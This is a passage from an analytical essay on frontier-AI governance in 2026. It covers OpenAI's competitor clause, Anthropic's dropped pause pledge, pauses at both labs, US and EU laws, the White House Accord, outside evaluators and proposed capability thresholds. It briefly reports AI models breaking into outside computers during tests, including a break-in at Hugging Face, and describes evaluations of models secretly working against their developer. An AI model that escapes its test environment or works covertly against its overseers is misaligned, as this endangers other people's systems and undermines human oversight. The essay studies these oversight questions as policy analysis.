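The clause makes much less sense for training and evaluation runs. A rival's careless test does not make OpenAI's tests less likely to break into somebody's computers, or reduce the harm if they do. If it read the condition on overall risk honestly, OpenAI could rarely meet it for these runs. But the clause covers all the safeguards the company requires "in that capability area", so it does not clearly exclude safeguards on these runs.

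The requirement to stay more protective than the rival keeps safeguards from falling indefinitely, because no company using such a clause could drop below the least careful one. But the least careful company then sets the minimum for all the others. Suppose one developer's safeguards are rated 2 out of 10 and everyone else's are rated 10. Under identical clauses, the others could all fall to 3. Each could argue that its own reduction added little to a risk that was already high, although together the reductions might add a lot.

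OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a rival does. On 30 November 2026, it complained that it increasingly had to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It can study a rival's released models but can hardly inspect the rival's training clusters.

A less conspicuous passage may matter more in practice. It says that when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. It does not require an announcement or a comparison with the rival's safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker protection as part of an ordinary decision, and nobody outside would know that competition had played a part.

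Fortune (2025) found experts divided over the new framework, with some praising its clearer risk categories and OpenAI's willingness to publish it. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports of shortened safety testing at OpenAI, which made any new flexibility look suspicious. Still, a clause with published conditions is better than silent non-compliance, because a company that invokes it has to admit what it is doing. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on a narrow reading of its own requirement instead of invoking the clause, so it didn't have to make such an admission about its rivals.

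### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, went further than OpenAI's rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

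Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and kept only a much narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Further revisions had brought the policy to version 3.3 by 26 May.

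Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy adds the stronger argument that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped and others did not. One board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

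The earlier example can test the claim about the world's safety. Suppose the lab's run has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster without the gate and 1 per cent with it, and the delay gives a rival a 40 per cent chance of arriving first. If the rival's run is as dangerous as the lab's run without a gate, the overall risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per cent, so pausing alone roughly halves the danger. The risk would rise above 5 per cent only if the rival's run had more than an 11 per cent chance of disaster. Such a rival may exist, but Anthropic would have to show that it does and that it is close enough to arrive first.

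Anthropic can reply that it has to look beyond a single race, because if it falls behind and stays there, it loses influence over everything that comes later. Amodei believes that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, although he says that the approach still works to some extent from behind. This argument is plausible, but it could excuse skipping almost any gate, since there will always be a later race to influence.

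Critics of the change object that a promise to pause is needed most when competitors refuse to pause. If the company will keep the promise only when waiting would not set it back much, the promise adds little to what the company would do anyway. Defenders of version 3.0 answer that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if others did not adopt similar rules. Both points are fair, but the second is hardly reassuring, because it means that recruits, customers and legislators had relied on a commitment that the company could withdraw under the same pressure they expected it to withstand.

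Because Anthropic rewrote its old rule instead of breaking it, its staff have no violation to point to. The new policy requires published risk reports with some outside review, so outsiders may learn more about the danger, but they have less basis for demanding that the company stop. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover this. The old policy named capability thresholds in advance for this purpose.

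Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November that pre-training of its next model would start in January instead of November, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision makes it harder to argue that competition rules out any unilateral pause. But it differs somewhat from the kind of commitment Kaplan had rejected, because Anthropic chose the timing and length when it already knew its own position and probably much about its rivals'. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

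### What rivals did when one lab paused

OpenAI's August pause was an early test of what happens when one leading company slows down and the others have not promised to do the same. OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The trade publication PYMNTS portrayed Meta as accelerating, under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. This does not show that Meta was responding to the pause, since a two-week gap is too short for a competitor to plan and train a large model. Meta may simply have kept to its own schedule, but OpenAI would lose ground in either case.

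Anthropic also stopped some of its work in August, because of break-ins by its own models rather than OpenAI's example. This suggests that accidents at several companies can slow a race without any agreement, by raising everyone's estimate of the danger at about the same time.

OpenAI appears to have suffered little immediate damage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for the newly released GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI was then short of computing power rather than customers, and its new monitoring made the shortage somewhat worse. Any harm from interrupted training would appear months later, as a weaker or delayed model, and would be difficult to separate from other factors.

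OpenAI's leaders nevertheless wanted rival laboratories to pause with them. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, describes an all-staff meeting at which Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement might be hard to reach. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) summed up the company's position in their headline, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The formula would predict this position from a company that expects to need more pauses, since a joint delay reduces q to zero. A company that wanted credit for caution while blaming others for the lack of it would also take this position.

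Later that month, OpenAI paused again, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Two days into that pause, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after its chief executive had published an essay calling for a slower pace. The model must have been ready before the pause began, so Anthropic was probably not exploiting the pause, but it did not wait for OpenAI.

When Anthropic delayed in November, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing common standards rather than delaying too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plan, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place for the latest on an index of coding agents.

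Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei's essay made news. Tech Trenches concedes that some of the rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. Investors had also had time to absorb the news, because the company's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

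The same newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. In its view, the company did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. But a rival willing to wait as long as Anthropic did would have to take the length of the delay on trust.

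## Checks from outside the lab: law, auditors and common standards

With a law or an outside inspector, rival companies could have more than trust to rely on. But as of December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI in the United States or the European Union required companies to get government permission before a training run. These laws mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report accidents.

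### What the laws require

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company chooses who approves these decisions and what standard they must meet. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It does not have to file anything before a training run.

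A company can also write a separate document to comply with the law, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did the same, writing a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If the stricter promises are only in the document not written for the law, the state may be unable to enforce them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would have been the first to judge that risk. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the final law closer to California's. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315.

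The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the EU threshold. The notice may therefore be due before training ends, but training can continue while the Commission reads it. Once a model is on the European market, the Commission can evaluate it and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

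Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. On paper, this is the broadest gate of these arrangements, since it covers development as well as release. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and usually sends its report on the model to the Commission's AI Office only around the time of release.

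| Law | Main duties | Outside approval before training, testing, internal use or release | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents | None | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow safety rules; report incidents within 72 hours | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
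| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | None, though the Commission can restrict a model already on the market | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which could influence a launch date. A $1 million fine is less than many frontier developers would lose if a large computing cluster stood idle for a day. The American laws rely more on embarrassment and on the risk that a proven violation will help people suing the company.

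China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. The rules do not apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally.

### Proposals for a government veto

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 outlines a federal law that would go much further. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as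 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest values for them.

A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a training run goes ahead unless the regulator objects in time. Amodei's outline would become a pre-approval gate only if the law also barred training from starting until the regulator had answered.

The outline includes one automatic delay. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to advance the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait. The delay would apply without proof that the model was dangerous. Safety research would be exempt, but techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, so a company could present much of its ordinary research as safety work. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days,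 according to Freedom Bunker.

Congress had passed none of this when Amodei wrote. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Although a ban needs no approver, somebody would still have to decide which planned models it covered.

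A court might also stop a run. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a story about a lawsuit seeking to halt AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A judge can order a company to stop only after someone has brought a case and persuaded her, so the work continues in the meantime.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor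 or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

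The accord is still useful because it covers training, which most of the older rules barely touched, and commits Meta and xAI to outside checks as well as the other companies. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and so can report that everything is working even if the company intends to start training runs without anyone's approval. Of the four layers, only the board committee has obvious authority over management, and its members are part of the company.

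The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, a company can drop its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise to the President.

### A standards body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before public release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could afford good engineers and enough computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

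His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies at first wanted federal oversight for their body too. By late September they had decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without legal backing, the authority could criticise or expel a member, but the company could keep training models as before. Hassabis's proposal also places the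 tests before public release, so a body that followed it closely would not have examined the OpenAI evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Competition law may limit what the authority can do. If rivals agree to delay their products, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei has conceded that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman said in September that companies can start without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. Both can be right, because sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how long to wait.

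### Evaluators inside the companies

In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices for training and deployment, and report incidents. Altman responded that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

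OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside evaluators on 16 November, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms. Depending on the task, the evaluators can use internal resources such as source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They can also talk to some of the researchers responsible for the work.

Apollo Research will use six people over four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement resembles contract work.

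None of the terms he quotes allows an evaluator to block or delay a run. METR's assessment concerns a run that OpenAI has already chosen, so it can improve the next decision but not stop that run from starting. Transluce may come closest to examining a gate, because the second assessment it plans with OpenAI, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

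Apollo and Transluce have different rules on publication. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders have no other way to learn about them.

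The arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are staying for weeks or months, cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and may speak only to certain people. Mowshowitz also notes that none of them has been assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety rules, the task Amodei considered central. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents but got a narrower assignment. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

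OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the accord has no provision on employee-level access. The company also calls this a first phase, so it may grant more access later.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise with several developers, in which the companies decided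 which non-public information METR could disclose.

Even at Anthropic, only METR has this much freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Each company also chooses its own evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement, which gives evaluators some reason to soften their criticism.

### OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds

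Hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards. OpenAI's post says that superintelligence should exceed human abilities only within limits, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The second principle is a gate that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how much their monitoring must improve before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

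OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main measure. A model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

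This measure has an advantage for a gate before training because developers can predict it fairly accurately from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. An approver could therefore know in advance that a planned run was likely to cross a threshold. By contrast, developers often discover practical abilities such as hacking only by testing the finished model.

Comparing companies is harder, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability, e<sup>−200</sup>, to a whole passage. One divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. The other divides it into 125 tokens and has a perplexity of e<sup>1.6</sup>, or about 5.0. The second looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.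 It would not correct for a company having trained its model on the test passage.

Perplexity also does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so checks on RL runs would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside it.

The post gives no values for the thresholds and does not say who would set them, judge the evidence or punish a developer that went ahead without that evidence. It leaves open whether "progress beyond" a threshold means training a model, using it or releasing it. The post acknowledges that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

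OpenAI's leaders were more specific about enforcement in May 2023, when they called for an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported. The 2026 thresholds would be more credible if such a body enforced them.

Outsiders could check much of the plan with existing methods. An independent organisation could keep a secret collection of recently written texts and measure each company's models on it with the same software. For the first threshold, which concerns monitoring, testers could insert known violations into records of a model's work and count how many the monitors find. Outsiders would also need a complete list of training runs, because otherwise a company could leave out a model that would fail. OpenAI's Control Room keeps such records for research jobs, but an outsider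 would still have to confirm that no large run went unrecorded.

### Whether an outsider should have to approve a run

The main argument for an outside approver is that her career does not depend on the run. She can also hold every competitor to the same rule, as the FDA did with its vaccine criteria, so a careful company loses less by waiting. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in June he compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers, and wanted an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The comparison also applies to training and testing, since in the United States even a prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight.

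Regulators can only enforce standards that someone knows how to write. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that early rules for poorly understood risks could be badly designed and obstruct progress, and that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He preferred rough commitments that companies try out and revise often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related objection that the most important requirements in a policy blueprint OpenAI published in June, such as evaluations of severe risks, depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not spell out.

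This is a good reason not to make a regulator certify that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to a permit that covers only containment. An inspector can check whether a cluster has a route to the internet, who can stop the run and how quickly, and whether anyone outside the research team has agreed to the run. The agency would need engineers as good as OpenAI's, who missed the flaws there, and would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

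The objection about delay is harder to dismiss, because a frontier company may change its plans for a run several times in a month, and the approver would have to review those changes too. If the law made every run wait for an understaffed agency, companies would lose months on harmless work. Giving the agency a deadline would help only if missing it did not count as approval. Otherwise, the most complicated requests would be the most likely to be approved unread. The law would therefore have to require permits for only a few runs. Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, and a regulator could narrow it further to runs that exceed a set size or give models access to tools.

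AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* objects to the whole approach, arguing that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It recommends making society more resilient instead. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against this view, since companies lost control of models in tests they had designed. But the known damage was limited, and much of the remedy was conventional computer security. A modest permit for risky runs is also far milder than the interventions this argument is mainly directed against.

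Smaller companies worry about who will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that laws designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the veto. Exempting small companies meets only part of this objection, because a newcomer would need a permit just when it had grown enough to threaten the leaders. By then, the agency's standards might assume equipment and procedures that only the leaders have. An agency that received public funding and published its reasons for refusing permits would be less open to capture than a standards body that its three largest members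 set up and pay for.

The last difficulty is developers who do not take part. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it in Europe. Unlike a pledge, a law can bind an unwilling company within a state's own market, but the state cannot license a training run in another country. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Amodei's answer is to block shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. This might preserve the American lead for a while, but it would not make a Chinese training run safer, and it could make Beijing less willing to agree to common limits.
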